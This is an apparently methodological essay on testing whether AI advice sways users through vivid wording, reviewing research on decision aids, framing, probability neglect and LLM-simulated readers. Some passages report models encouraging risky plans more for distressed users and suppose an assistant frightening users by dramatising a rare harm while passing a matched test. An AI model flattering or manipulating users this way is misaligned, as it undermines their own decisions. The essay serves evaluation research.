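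With several sets of texts, the tester can include each set's rating difference in the model and estimate what readers would choose if that difference were zero. This works only if the difference varies between sets, and eight sets give a rough estimate at best. Unreliable ratings also leave part of the imbalance uncorrected. The tester can reduce the average imbalance from the start by selecting sets so that the job text is slightly stronger in half of them and the parent text in the other half, which brings the average near zero.

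### An audit of facts and emotion

Ratings can match even though one text has lost a fact. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) show how to check for this in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*. They tested whether six commercial models encourage a risky plan more when the user is distressed. In one case, an office worker who has about 500 followers and earns $75 a month from writing wants to quit and write full time. Some simulated users gave only the facts, while others gave the same facts and also expressed burnout or desperation.

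The researchers audited all 324 conversations. They checked that the facts were the same in every condition and that only the distressed users expressed emotion. A separate language model checked each conversation for completeness. The final data had no violations, but in the first round many replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro broke off after a few words and some from GPT-5.5 were empty, which made both models look unaffected by emotion. After the researchers collected the replies again, distress raised Gemini's encouragement by 22.6 points out of 100 and GPT-5.5's by 13.2.

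A Google model had scored the encouragement, so Shin and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score every conversation again. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.89, and the average effect of distress was 12.9 points with the first and 13.9 with the second. Both judges were also among the models tested, so the second was independent only in that it came from another company. Two of the researchers also scored 72 replies. Their average scores correlated at 0.70 with the first judge's ranking but were about 24 points higher than its scores. A model's scores may therefore be usable for comparing texts even when they are inaccurate.

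To check matched texts, the tester can give two models from different companies the list of facts and one unlabelled text at a time. Each model marks every fact as present, missing or changed, lists anything added, and notes which sentences express or evoke emotion. A person then settles any disagreements.

The auditors also need a rule for feelings that are also relevant facts. Shin and colleagues counted burnout as emotion, although it is also a reason to leave a job. Under the rule, "your mother is lonely" counts as a fact if it is on the original list and as added emotion if it isn't.

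### Readers' own ratings of balance

Medical researchers have long dealt with a related problem in patient decision aids, the leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options for a treatment or screening test. Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, reviewed 40 articles that addressed balance. Only 12 defined it, and only 10 reported measuring it with at least ten people. All 10 of these studies asked patients or other users, and the share who judged the aid balanced ranged from 16 to 96 per cent.

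In the six studies of aids that displayed the options side by side, between 71 and 96 per cent of users called the aid balanced, compared with 16 to 57 per cent in the four studies where the aid had no such display or the reviewers couldn't tell. But nobody had randomly assigned the display, and the studies measured balance differently. According to *Summary of Patient Decision Aid Studies*, the review's supplementary table, three of the four lower-scoring studies counted only people who answered "completely balanced", and the fourth counted only those who saw the aid as neither for nor against screening. Only one of the six studies with side-by-side displays clearly used "completely balanced", and it had the lowest score in that group. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from less strict measures of balance.

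*Development and pilot testing of a decision aid* compared successive drafts of an aid about care after breast cancer. Three of five readers thought the first draft favoured one option. The developers gave both options similar headings and lengths, but three of five readers in the next round still saw a slant. After the developers added a side-by-side table, everyone in the third round found the aid balanced. The groups were tiny, but the second round suggests that similar headings and lengths alone may not make a text seem fair.

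A later review, *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen and colleagues, 2021), included 64 articles, of which 42 measured balance. That proportion is much higher than in the 2013 review, but both reviews selected articles partly for their attention to balance, so neither shows how often developers in general measure it. Only eight of the 64 articles examined what might cause bias. Martin and colleagues recommend testing new features for bias with experiments, as well as asking patients and experts what they think.

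A useful balance question shows which option a text favours, if any. In *The development of a decision aid to support Hodgkin lymphoma survivors*, 28 of 38 people called an aid about lung cancer screening balanced, nine thought it favoured screening, and one thought it favoured not screening. If the ten who saw a slant had been equally likely to name either side, a split this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. For the job-or-parent texts, the tester can ask whether the advice favours moving, staying or neither, and whether any slant is clear or slight.

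These ratings can't replace the other checks, because readers may not notice what influences them. Someone who badly wants to move might also see a fair text as favouring the parent. If the tester puts the matched text in a side-by-side table to make it look fairer, every other version needs the same layout, or the comparison will mix the effects of layout and vividness.

### Common failures and their signs

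| Failure | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The pretest had too few raters. | The difference is not significant, but the 90 per cent interval extends past the margin. |
| One option is more vivid. | The interval lies mostly or wholly to one side of zero and crosses the margin. |
| The texts match but neither is vivid. | The two options pass the equivalence test, but score little higher than their flat versions. |
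| Different feelings cancel out. | Total intensity matches, but the separate scales for pleasant and unpleasant feelings don't. |
| One sentence dominates. | The averages match, but the highest-rated sentence in one text scores far above any in the other. |
| A text divides its readers. | The averages match, but one text has a larger standard deviation or ratings bunched at both ends. |
| The result depends on one set of texts. | The effect shrinks or disappears when the tester leaves that set out. |
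| A fact is missing, added or changed. | The auditors' lists differ between versions, or readers' answers about the background do. |
| Software cut a text short. | The text is unusually short, or the last facts on the list are missing. |
| A model judge favours one style. | A judge from another company, or a human sample, reverses its verdicts. |
| Readers sense a slant. | Most of those who call the text unbalanced name the same option. |

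## What equal vividness does to choices

If the effects of vividness on two options cancelled out, people would make the same choices with equally vivid descriptions as with flat ones, and a tester could use either kind as the baseline. Very few experiments have included both kinds, so much of the evidence comes from studies that tested only part of the comparison.

### Patient stories for both treatments

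Ubel, Jepson and Baron came closest in two studies published in 2001. They asked prospective jurors in Philadelphia to imagine choosing between two treatments for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. The jurors read that angioplasty, which widens a narrowed artery from the inside, helps 50 per cent of patients, and that bypass surgery, which routes blood around the blockage, helps 75 per cent. Most of them also read testimonials from invented patients who had or hadn't benefited.

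| Study | Angioplasty stories | Bypass stories | Chose bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 good, 1 bad | 1 good, 1 bad | 30% |
| First | 1 good, 1 bad | 3 good, 1 bad | 44% |
| Second | 2 good, 2 bad | 2 good, 2 bad | 34% |
| Second | 2 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 1 bad | 37% |
| Second | None | None | 58% |

Making both options equally vivid did not return choices to the flat baseline. In the second study, 34 per cent chose bypass surgery when each treatment had two good and two bad stories, 24 points fewer than with statistics alone. Part of that drop could be a sensible response to misleading evidence, because the equal mix of stories makes the treatments look equally good. But the share was still 21 points lower with three good stories and one bad one, which match the 75 per cent success rate. In the earlier worked example, matched vividness shifted choices by only 5 points.

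The proportion of good stories made a difference of 14 points in the first study (*p* = 0.002) and 3 points in the second (*p* = 0.59). One possible reason for the gap is that in the first study, the version with more good bypass stories had four stories about bypass surgery and only two about angioplasty, so bypass surgery got more space as well as a better record. In the second study, each treatment had four stories in both versions. The second result is also imprecise. Its 95 per cent interval, worked back from the *p* value, runs from roughly −8 to 14 points, so it doesn't exclude an effect as large as the first study's.

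The 30 and 44 per cent come from one study and the other three figures from another, so comparing 58 with 30 compares two separately recruited groups of jurors. Even within the second study, the people who read no stories were "a separate set of participants". The 21- and 24-point drops are therefore experimental effects only if people were randomly assigned to that set.

Besides adding vividness, the stories made the questionnaire longer and gave jurors extra cases to count as evidence. A better flat version would have described the same invented patients plainly, for example by stating that three of four had benefited. Because no group read stories about only one treatment, the results don't show whether the stories made surgery less appealing, angioplasty more appealing, or both. A failed operation may sound worse than a failed angioplasty.

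Ubel and colleagues concluded that proportionate stories may change choices in ways that "cannot automatically be assumed to be optimal". In a later review, Bekker and colleagues found insufficient evidence that adding personal stories to decision aids helps people make informed decisions. Neither finding shows that patients choose better without stories.

### Conversations with two future selves

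*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used conversations as the vivid material. The researchers recruited 192 people in the United States, aged 18 to 28, who each named a real decision they were facing, such as whether to take a job in New York or stay in their current one. Most then talked with one or more avatars, simulated versions of themselves 30 years older who had taken a particular path. Each avatar had the person's artificially aged face and cloned voice, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its words. The researchers designed every avatar to present the best realistic version of its path.

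The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. Those in the control group thought about the decision in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready. The others talked for at least seven minutes with an avatar for option A, an avatar for option B, both of these, or both plus a third avatar for an option the system had invented. Everyone stated a preference before and after. The published percentages imply these numbers of people:

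| Group | People | Switched to A | Switched to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 37 | 3 (8.1%) | 1 (2.7%) |
| Avatar for A | 38 | 7 (18.4%) | Not reported |
| Avatar for B | 39 | Not reported | 6 (15.4%) |
| Avatars for both | 38 | 8 (21.1%) | 5 (13.2%) |

Of the people who met both avatars, 34.2 per cent switched to A or B, compared with 10.8 per cent of the control group. The reported *p* value of 0.015 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same counts gives 0.026, so the difference is probably real. The evidence that a single avatar persuades people is much weaker. The abstract describes this effect as significant, but the reported *p* values are 0.068 for A and 0.054 for B, and two-sided tests on the counts in the table give about 0.31 and 0.11. The article gives the control group's rate of switching to B as both 5.3 and 2.7 per cent, but only the lower figure fits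 the total of 10.8 per cent.

Among people who met both avatars, eight switched to A and five to B, a net movement of 8 percentage points towards A. In the control group, the net movement was 5 points, but only a third as many people changed their minds. Leaving aside the few who preferred some other option, a tester who compared only final shares would find a difference of 2 or 3 points between the groups and might conclude that the avatars had almost no effect.

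Poonsiriwong and colleagues see the extra switching as engagement and recommend showing several future selves by default, because this "increases decision engagement without producing directional bias". Someone who has only pictured one path might well learn something from picturing the other. Participants also rated the avatars' accounts of achievements and life satisfaction as more valuable than their emotional content (5.85 against 5.01). This suggests they were looking for reasons, although people don't always know what influenced them.

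One reason to think the avatars distorted people's choices is that Claude invented these futures. A person who gave up medicine for engineering after meeting a contented old engineer had learned nothing reliable about engineering. People would also switch in both directions if the avatars merely unsettled them, and those who switched reported weaker intentions to follow through. The researchers suggest that these people had recognised a better option but not yet committed to it. However, the avatars didn't reduce people's inner conflict about the decision or increase their sense of agency any more than thinking alone did.

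The researchers had already asked everyone about their goals and values, so they could have checked whether people switched to the option that suited those goals better. More switches like that would suggest engagement, while switches unrelated to people's goals would suggest distortion. Adding a group that talked with two plain-spoken advisers who gave the same information would have separated the effect of vividness from the effect of having a conversation.

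In the job-or-parent test, readers could say which way they lean after reading the shared scenario but before reading the advice. The tester could then measure how many readers switch, as well as the final share choosing each option. However, some readers might stick with their first answer to seem consistent.

The group with three avatars shows that a vivid text can also change a choice by adding an option. In that group, 20 per cent ended up preferring the invented option, while 2.7 per cent of the control group preferred something other than A or B. A matched text could have a similar effect if it mentions moving the parent to the new city when the assistant's answer did not.

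### Competition for attention

One theory predicts that a matched text will return choices to the flat baseline. Taylor and Thompson's review found little effect of vividness overall, but Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman (2011) point out in *Who Believes the Hype?* that it did find some, particularly where vivid information contrasted clearly with pallid information. A natural explanation is that a vivid description draws people's limited attention away from a plain one beside it. If both are vivid, neither has this advantage. In the five-version design, the one-sided effect would then be large and the matched shift close to zero.

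This theory supports matching, because matching the options removes the contrast between them without making either dull. It also explains why so many experiments found no effect. When researchers give one group a vivid message and another group a pallid one, the two messages never compete.

In *Beyond the Obvious*, Pham, Meyvis and Zhou (2000) asked 83 Belgian students to imagine that they had won a holiday, described in a few plain words, and were offered a cruise in exchange, described in a friend's vivid testimonial. Students rated their own prize as less attractive when the testimonial was enthusiastic than when it was lukewarm (4.90 against 5.46). The quality of the plainly described prize made no difference to how they rated the cruise. However, vividness may not explain the lower ratings, because any holiday can look worse beside a better one and the study had no version in which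 both were described vividly.

In *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) presented messages on two social issues either as if by accident or with an instruction to pay attention. When people came across a message by accident, the vivid version was less memorable and less persuasive than the pallid one. When they were told to pay attention, vividness made no difference. This is the opposite of what we would expect if vividness worked by attracting attention, because it should then help most when people are free to attend to whatever they like.

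The researchers' explanation is that vivid details distract people from the argument. This doesn't rule out competition between two options, which the experiment didn't include, but it suggests a different risk for matched texts. If the details distract a reader from the reasons for both options, the reader may choose on habit or first impressions. Attention may also differ between the test and real life. Paid readers in an experiment know they have to read the advice, while a user may skim it on a phone.

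Political scientists have tested direct competition between frames, messages that present an issue in terms of one consideration. If a hate group plans a rally, one frame might stress free speech and an opposing frame might stress public safety. Sniderman and Theriault reported in 2004 that a single frame could push opinions either way, but people who received both tended to side with their existing values. In 2007, Chong and Druckman added a control group without frames and varied the frames' strength, which other people had rated beforehand. Opposing frames of equal strength tended to cancel out, leaving opinions near those of the control group, while a strong frame usually beat a weak one.

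This is the best evidence that balanced presentation can restore an unframed baseline, but it applies only partly to vividness. Frames give people different reasons, whereas a matched text should give the same reasons as the flat one. The researchers also matched frames on how persuasive people found them, which should make opposing texts nearly cancel out whatever their style. Matching texts on vividness may not do this. The second Philadelphia study used equal numbers of bypass and angioplasty stories, and the share choosing surgery still fell by more than 20 points.

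### Readers who respond differently

Two equally vivid texts can also affect choices unequally because of who reads them. Hales and colleagues tested whether vivid news matters more to people who don't want to hear it. They gave business students a stake in a real company. Half held a long position, which gained if the company's earnings grew faster than analysts expected, and half held a short position, which gained if growth fell short. The students also earned more for accurate forecasts, which gave them a reason not to be swayed by the wording.

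All the students saw the same accounts and read five news items about Alpha, each beside an item about a similar company, Beta. In the vivid version, Alpha's sales "jumped" or its earnings "plunged", and in the pallid version they increased or declined. The news about Beta was always pallid. The first experiment tested good news on 72 students, and the second tested bad news on 65. The table shows the average forecast of Alpha's earnings growth.

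| News | Position | Vivid | Pallid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Long (news welcome) | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Good | Short (news unwelcome) | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Bad | Long (news unwelcome) | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Bad | Short (news welcome) | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Vivid wording moved forecasts about 3 points in the direction of unwelcome news but had no significant effect when the news was welcome. Hales and colleagues think people examine unwelcome news more closely and so notice its wording. In line with this, 34 per cent of students who read unwelcome vivid news later mentioned the language without being asked, compared with 21 per cent of those who read welcome vivid news. The groups had only 15 to 18 students each, and the tests of the main predictions were one-sided. With a two-sided test, the effect of unwelcome good news would fall just short of significance.

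If people respond to advice in the same way, the effect of a text that describes both options equally vividly depends on what its readers already prefer. Suppose 70 out of 100 readers lean towards taking the job and 30 towards staying. Suppose also that a vivid description of an option persuades one in ten of the readers who lean against it and has no effect on those who already prefer it.

| Version | Choose the job | How the number changes |
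|---|---|---|
| Both flat | 70 | |
| Only the job vivid | 73 | 3 of the 30 who leaned towards staying switch |
| Only the parent vivid | 63 | 7 of the 70 who leaned towards the job switch |
| Both vivid | 66 | 3 switch one way and 7 the other |

The two texts are equally strong here, but the matched shift is −4 points because more readers could be persuaded by the parent's side. If readers had started out evenly divided, the shift would have been zero even though ten of them would have switched. This mechanism pulls choices towards an even split, so it can't by itself explain the second Philadelphia study, where the share choosing surgery fell from 58 per cent to well below half.

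People also differ in how clearly they form mental images. In another experiment, Pham and colleagues asked 74 students and employees at Columbia University to choose between two cruises. Each cruise was described with four plain facts and vivid testimonials from earlier travellers. The testimonials clearly favoured one cruise, while the facts favoured neither. Participants also rated which cruise looked better on the facts alone and on the testimonials alone, then filled in a questionnaire on how clearly they could imagine things like a setting sun or the feel of sand.

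The researchers estimated how strongly each of the two ratings predicted the choice. In the table, a weight of 1 means that a one-point change in the rating went with a one-point change on the scale of intended choice.

| Clarity of mental images | Weight of facts | Weight of testimonials |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Middle third | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Strongest third | 0.92 | 0.08 |

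People with weak mental imagery relied on the testimonials and ignored the facts, while people with strong imagery did the opposite. Pham and colleagues suggest that people with strong imagery immerse themselves in a problem and look past its most obvious information. The testimonials were both more vivid and more clear-cut than the facts, so either quality could explain the result. Each third of the sample contained only about 25 people, and the decline in the testimonials' weight as imagery grew stronger was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.10).

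Neither study answers the main question, since the investors never read vivid news about both companies and the cruise study had no version without testimonials. But both suggest that the matched shift depends on the readers as well as the two texts. Random assignment spreads different kinds of reader evenly across the versions, so the comparison is fair for the people who took part. The result may not hold for the assistant's users if, for example, more of them already lean towards staying with their parents. The tester can check by estimating the shift separately for readers who lean each way, although each subgroup then needs roughly as many readers as the original comparison.

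### Language models as simulated readers

Detecting a 5-point shift takes about 1,570 people per version, so a tester may want to simulate them with a language model. Some evidence supports this. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated 0.85 with the real ones, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

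A high correlation means that a model's predictions separate large effects from small ones and usually have the right direction, but their sizes can still be wrong. Predictions that were all twice the true size would correlate just as well. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured this error directly. They had three small models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate.

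The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, with errors 7% larger. But their predictions of the interventions' average effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. Errors of about 9 points are large enough to obscure a matched shift of 5 points.

When Li and Ji chose the prompt that made individual answers most realistic, the estimated effects also became less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed or supported. Belief and action were also more closely linked in the models' answers than in people's. The correlation between the two was 0.39 in one model's simulated answers and 0.11 among people. A simulated reader might therefore choose to stay near the parent just because the text made staying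 sound admirable.

Training on human data can help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers from 210 experiments. In experiments the best model hadn't seen, its answers matched the distribution of human answers 26 per cent better than before training. But this too measures how realistic the answers are, which Li and Ji found to be almost unrelated to the accuracy of the effects. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) also reports that models that predict economic experiments have blind spots on gender, ethnicity and social norms, and families' expectations about who should look after an ailing parent involve all three.

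In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a problem that affects counterbalancing. They told five open models to act as an investor who either liked or disliked risk and had no preference about colour. The simulated investor chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. One fund's brochure had a vivid colour and the other's a muted one, and the prompt said the colours had been assigned at random. The colour names are an irrelevant part of the presentation, much like vivid descriptions in advice, though they are not vivid in the same sense.

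The researchers measured how much more often the risk-loving investor chose the volatile fund than the risk-averse one did. Averaged over the models, the difference was 95 percentage points when the volatile fund had the vivid colour and 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. Three of the five models accounted for this gap, while the other two showed almost none. For four of the five models, the average difference across the two arrangements was less than 90 per cent of the difference without colour labels, even though averaging should have cancelled the influence of colour.

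The likely reason is a ceiling. An effect of 95 points can hardly grow, so a helpful colour adds little while an unhelpful one can take away a lot. The same can happen with human readers when a choice is lopsided. Suppose 90 per cent choose the job when both texts are flat, and a vivid description adds 1 to the log-odds of the option it describes. The job's share is then 96 per cent when only the job is vivid and 77 per cent when only the parent is. These average 86 per cent, which is below the flat baseline even though vividness helps both options equally. Making both descriptions vivid would return the share to 90 per cent if their effects did not interact.

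Asking the simulated investors about their preferences didn't reveal the problem. Two of the models correctly reported having no colour preference at least 97 per cent of the time and still showed large gaps. Telling the models to ignore the colours didn't remove the gaps either. In a separate test with 477 invented scenarios, changing only the investor's attitude to risk or time altered supposedly unrelated choices, such as phone case colour, in 38 to 76 per cent of them, depending on the model. A tester who describes a simulated reader as ambitious may therefore also change how that reader reacts to the style of a text.

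Hwang and colleagues tested vividness directly and found that vivid rewriting reversed about as many decisions as paraphrasing did. But they never made both options vivid, so their results can't show whether matching the options' vividness restores a model's original choice.

In another rewrite, the researchers gave the rejected option short-term consequences and the chosen one long-term consequences. Models then reversed 23 to 38 per cent of their decisions, compared with 16 to 23 per cent after a paraphrase. This suggests that closeness in time has a clearer effect than action-filled wording, and it supports using the same time span for both options in the template. Telling the models to evaluate the options objectively increased reversals after vivid rewriting from 9–17 per cent to 46–54 per cent.

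The models in these studies were mostly small or are now old, and a newer model might predict people's choices better. A tester can check by giving it earlier experiments that it hasn't seen in training and comparing the predicted effects, rather than the individual answers, with the real ones. Until a model passes such a check on vivid and flat advice, simulated readers are useful mainly for screening. A tester can use them to spot a text that leads to very different choices from its paraphrase, or to pick the few pairs of texts worth testing on people. They can't show that a matched shift is smaller than 5 points, or replace readers whose own mother is ailing. But if the assistant is advising an AI agent that makes the choice itself, the tester needs to measure that agent's reactions.

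## When the options differ in severity or likelihood

In the sample texts about the job and the parent, every gain and loss is certain, and no loss is dire. In other decisions, one option carries a small chance of something terrible and the other a large chance of something annoying. If the tester makes two such harms equally moving, the matched text may itself mislead readers.

Suppose that moving away brings a 1 per cent chance that the mother will fall and lie on the kitchen floor all night with nobody to find her. Staying brings a 60 per cent chance of a pay freeze. On a scale from 0 to 100, people in the user's position rate the fall 80 and the pay freeze 10. The expected burden of each harm is its probability times its severity:

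*fall*: 0.01 × 80 = 0.8

*pay freeze*: 0.60 × 10 = 6

By this measure, the pay freeze weighs 7.5 times as much as the fall. But the matched text has one scene for each, and a reader who judges by the strength of the scenes will weigh the two harms equally, giving the rare one much more weight than it should have. To match the scenes, the writer also has to make a pay freeze seem as harrowing as a night on the floor, or make the fall seem no worse than a disappointing letter.

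Multiplying severity by likelihood is a simplification. It assumes that 80 is eight times as bad as 10, and a careful person may want to give up more to avoid a disaster than its expected burden would justify. But the objection only requires that severity and likelihood should both count for something. Equal intensity removes the difference in severity and ignores likelihood.

### How strong feelings affect the use of probabilities

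Strong feelings may keep readers from correcting for the odds, even when the text states them. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that people react sharply when an emotional outcome goes from impossible to possible, but respond little to whether it is fairly unlikely or fairly likely.

In one of their experiments, 40 people chose between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35 per cent preferred the kiss, but when the chance of getting it was 1 per cent, 70 per cent did. This result did not replicate when Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment with 7,218 people. They found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51 per cent choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely.

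In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) report that in another of the experiments, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. To avoid the same chances of a $20 penalty, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18.

*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) provides stronger evidence because each participant put their own monetary value on the outcomes. Students in Basel first said how much extra they would pay for a drug without a given side effect. They then chose between drugs with different chances of different side effects, and between gambles with the same chances of losing the sums they had named. For example, someone who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might choose between a 15 per cent chance of fever and a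 10 per cent chance of insomnia, and separately between a 15 per cent chance of losing 20 francs and a 10 per cent chance of losing 25. Another study replaced side effects with hotel extras that people could win, such as a sea view.

| Outcomes | People | Choices of the better expected value | People whose choices best fit a rule that ignores probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 40 | 49.4% (money: 61.0%) | 45.0% (money: 5.0%) |
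| Hotel extras | 80 | 70.5% (money: 83.9%) | 38.8% (money: 4.4%) |
| Side effects, new group | 96 | 56.7% (money: 71.7%) | 76.0% (money: 20.8%) |

In the last study, the students had to click on boxes to see each outcome and probability. They looked at probabilities 5.5 times per problem when the outcomes were money and 4.0 times when the outcomes were side effects. They also looked at the outcomes less often when these were side effects, 4.5 times compared with 5.6 for money. The students therefore paid less attention to the probabilities of side effects but didn't ignore them, even though a rule without probabilities described many of their choices well.

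Pachur and colleagues also fitted a standard formula for the weight that people give to a probability *p*:

*w*(*p*) = *h·pˢ* ÷ [*h·pˢ* + (1 − *p*)*ˢ*]

Here *s* is people's sensitivity to probability, and *h* raises or lowers all the weights. If both are 1, the weight equals the probability. As *s* approaches 0, every chance between impossible and certain gets the same weight. In the last study, *s* was 0.597 for money and 0.001 for side effects, with *h* at 0.931 and 5.277. These values can be applied to the fall and the pay freeze:

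| | Weight of a 1% chance | Weight of a 60% chance | Fall (80 × weight) | Pay freeze (10 × weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As with money | 0.06 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| As with side effects | 0.84 | 0.84 | 67 | 8.4 |

The fall counts slightly less than the pay freeze if people treat the two harms as they treated money, but eight times as much if they treat them as they treated side effects. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers fitted the formula to everyone's pooled choices. *s* was about the same for hotel extras (0.624) as for money (0.599), so the loss of sensitivity may be specific to unpleasant outcomes.

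One objection to these studies is that people can multiply 25 francs by 10 per cent but can't multiply insomnia by a probability. Pachur and colleagues reply that sensitivity to probability was also lower for the more upsetting side effects than for the milder ones, though neither kind came with a number. In related work, the difference remained when people saw the money values beside the side effects. Philips, Pachur and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, replicated the main result with 153 Belgian students, who chose the option with the better expected value about 80 per cent of the time for money and about 65 per cent for side effects. The researchers still could not fully rule out an effect of the format.

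Experiments with real unpleasant outcomes have produced conflicting results. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people choosing between lotteries over electric shocks weighted probabilities much as people do with money. In *Money does not stink*, people handled probabilities differently when gambling with unpleasant odours than with money.

All these studies compare different outcomes, whereas a tester describes the same outcome in different ways. Zeckhauser and Sunstein came closer to the tester's situation when they asked 67 Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read only that the risk was cancer. Others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs.

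| Risk | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $212 |

The vivid wording multiplied the payment for the smaller risk by 3.6 and hardly changed the payment for the larger one. Students who read the vivid description may have thought they faced a worse cancer, but that should have raised both payments by a similar factor. The figures are rough because each group had 13 to 20 students and the top answer was "$800 or more". Still, they suggest that vividness adds most weight to the least likely harms, as the objection predicts.

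Sunstein (2002), who named the phenomenon in *Probability Neglect*, acknowledges that large differences in probability often do affect people, though less than standard theory predicts. People also give the odds more attention when they can easily see what they lose by neglecting them, and someone comparing two options can at least see what they would give up to avoid the rare harm. A tester should therefore expect readers to give the odds some weight, but too little.

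### Three matching rules

A tester could make every option equally intense, make intensity proportional to severity, or make the number of stories proportional to frequency. The table shows how much weight the fall would get relative to the pay freeze under each rule, first if readers take full account of likelihood and then if they ignore it. For the frequency rule, "likelihood" means the number of stories, and each story's intensity matches the severity of its harm. The ratio of expected burdens is 1 to 7.5.

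| Rule | Readers use likelihood | Readers ignore likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Equal intensity | 1 to 60 | 1 to 1 |
| Intensity in proportion to severity | 1 to 7.5 | 8 to 1 |
| Stories in proportion to frequency | 1 to 7.5 | 8 to 1 |

Equal intensity gives every option the same strength of feeling. This assumes that the options deserve equal feeling, even though the rule seems to need no judgement from the tester. In the example, it gives the wrong ratio in both columns, making the fall count too little if readers weigh the odds carefully and too much if they don't. Still, it does less damage than the other rules when readers ignore likelihood, because it keeps the graver scene from dominating the choice.

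Scaling emotional intensity to severity keeps the amount of feeling per unit of harm constant, but someone has to rate how severe each harm is. If the tester does, the tester's own values influence a test about values. A tester who thinks family comes first will rate the fall 95 and describe it with matching intensity. An assistant that treats career and family more evenly will then appear to favour the job, because the test is measuring how far the assistant disagrees with the tester.

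Asking users for the ratings helps, but people's answers vary widely. In Pachur and colleagues' first study, the median payment to avoid memory loss was 50 francs, but the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 9 to 400. The results also depend on the scale. Memory loss was five times as bad as fatigue by median payment, but only 2.3 times as bad by ratings of how upset people would be. Ratings may also depend on the description people read, so a flat description of the fall could make it seem less severe than it is.

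Matching the number of stories about each outcome to its frequency keeps the proportions in the text true to life, as with the proportionate testimonials about heart treatments. The tester has to decide which group to take the frequency from, because the 1 per cent figure might be right for mothers of the same age but wrong for those who already need the banister.

This rule also handles rare harms badly. With ten stories per option, six would show a pay freeze, but the tester would have to show the fall either never or ten times too often. Showing it at the right rate takes 100 stories. Even then, readers may not take in the numbers. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) argue in *Music, pandas, and muggers* that when people value something by feeling rather than by calculation, they are relatively insensitive to how much of it there is. If they are right, sixty letters about frozen pay will feel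 much less than sixty times as bad as one.

### Matching the craft and leaving the feeling free

One reply to the objection is that the tester should match only the craft of the writing, meaning its viewpoint, length, concreteness and number of details. How strongly readers feel about each option can then follow from the facts. Here are two scenes of 18 words each:

- You ring at nine and nobody picks up. Your mother has been on the kitchen floor since supper.
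- You open the letter at your desk. The salary printed on it is the same as last year's.

Both texts put the user in a particular place and show the harm through one ordinary object or room. Almost everyone would find the scene about the mother more painful, but the tester hasn't had to decide how much more. Readers judge the severity by their own values, as a test of advice about their own lives should allow. The two texts must still pass the checks on clarity and concreteness, but the tester reports the ratings of pleasant and unpleasant feelings instead of equalising them.

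This accounts for severity but not likelihood. Each scene shows its harm happening, and nothing in the writing makes one seem sixty times as likely as the other. If readers neglect the odds, they will give the fall eight times as much weight as the pay freeze. That is further from the ratio of the expected burdens than equal intensity would be.

That error can also hide manipulation. Suppose an assistant frightens users into staying by dramatising the fall, and describes the pay freeze just as skilfully. A baseline with matched craft contains the same two scenes, including the exaggerated fall, so readers of both texts would make similar choices and the assistant would pass.

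Matching the options in length and detail still leaves the tester with some judgement about severity. With the same number of words and details, the tester could have shown the mother shaken but unhurt when the neighbour found her the next morning. The choice of moment partly determines how bad the harm looks, so the tester should pick a typical case and record the reason.

### Risk displays beside the stories

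A pictograph, or icon array, shows likelihood more directly. It is a grid of figures, typically 100, with one coloured in for each person who has a given outcome. The fall would have one coloured figure and the pay freeze would have sixty.

Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, tested the effect of showing pictographs alongside patients' stories. Participants read the cure rates and the stories, then made the same choice between bypass surgery and angioplasty as the Philadelphia jurors. In the second of two studies, 40 per cent of participants who saw a pictograph chose bypass surgery, compared with 27 per cent of those who did not (*p* ≈ 0.01, calculated from the reported test statistic). A quiz meant to make people think through the trade-off made no difference (28 per cent chose bypass surgery without it and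 27 per cent with it).

The remedy appears to work only partly. Of the Philadelphia jurors who read no stories, 58 per cent chose surgery, compared with 40 per cent here, although comparing separate studies is risky. More recent experiments on a drug trial also found that icon arrays improved people's opinion of an effective drug but did not cancel the effect of one patient's story of failure.

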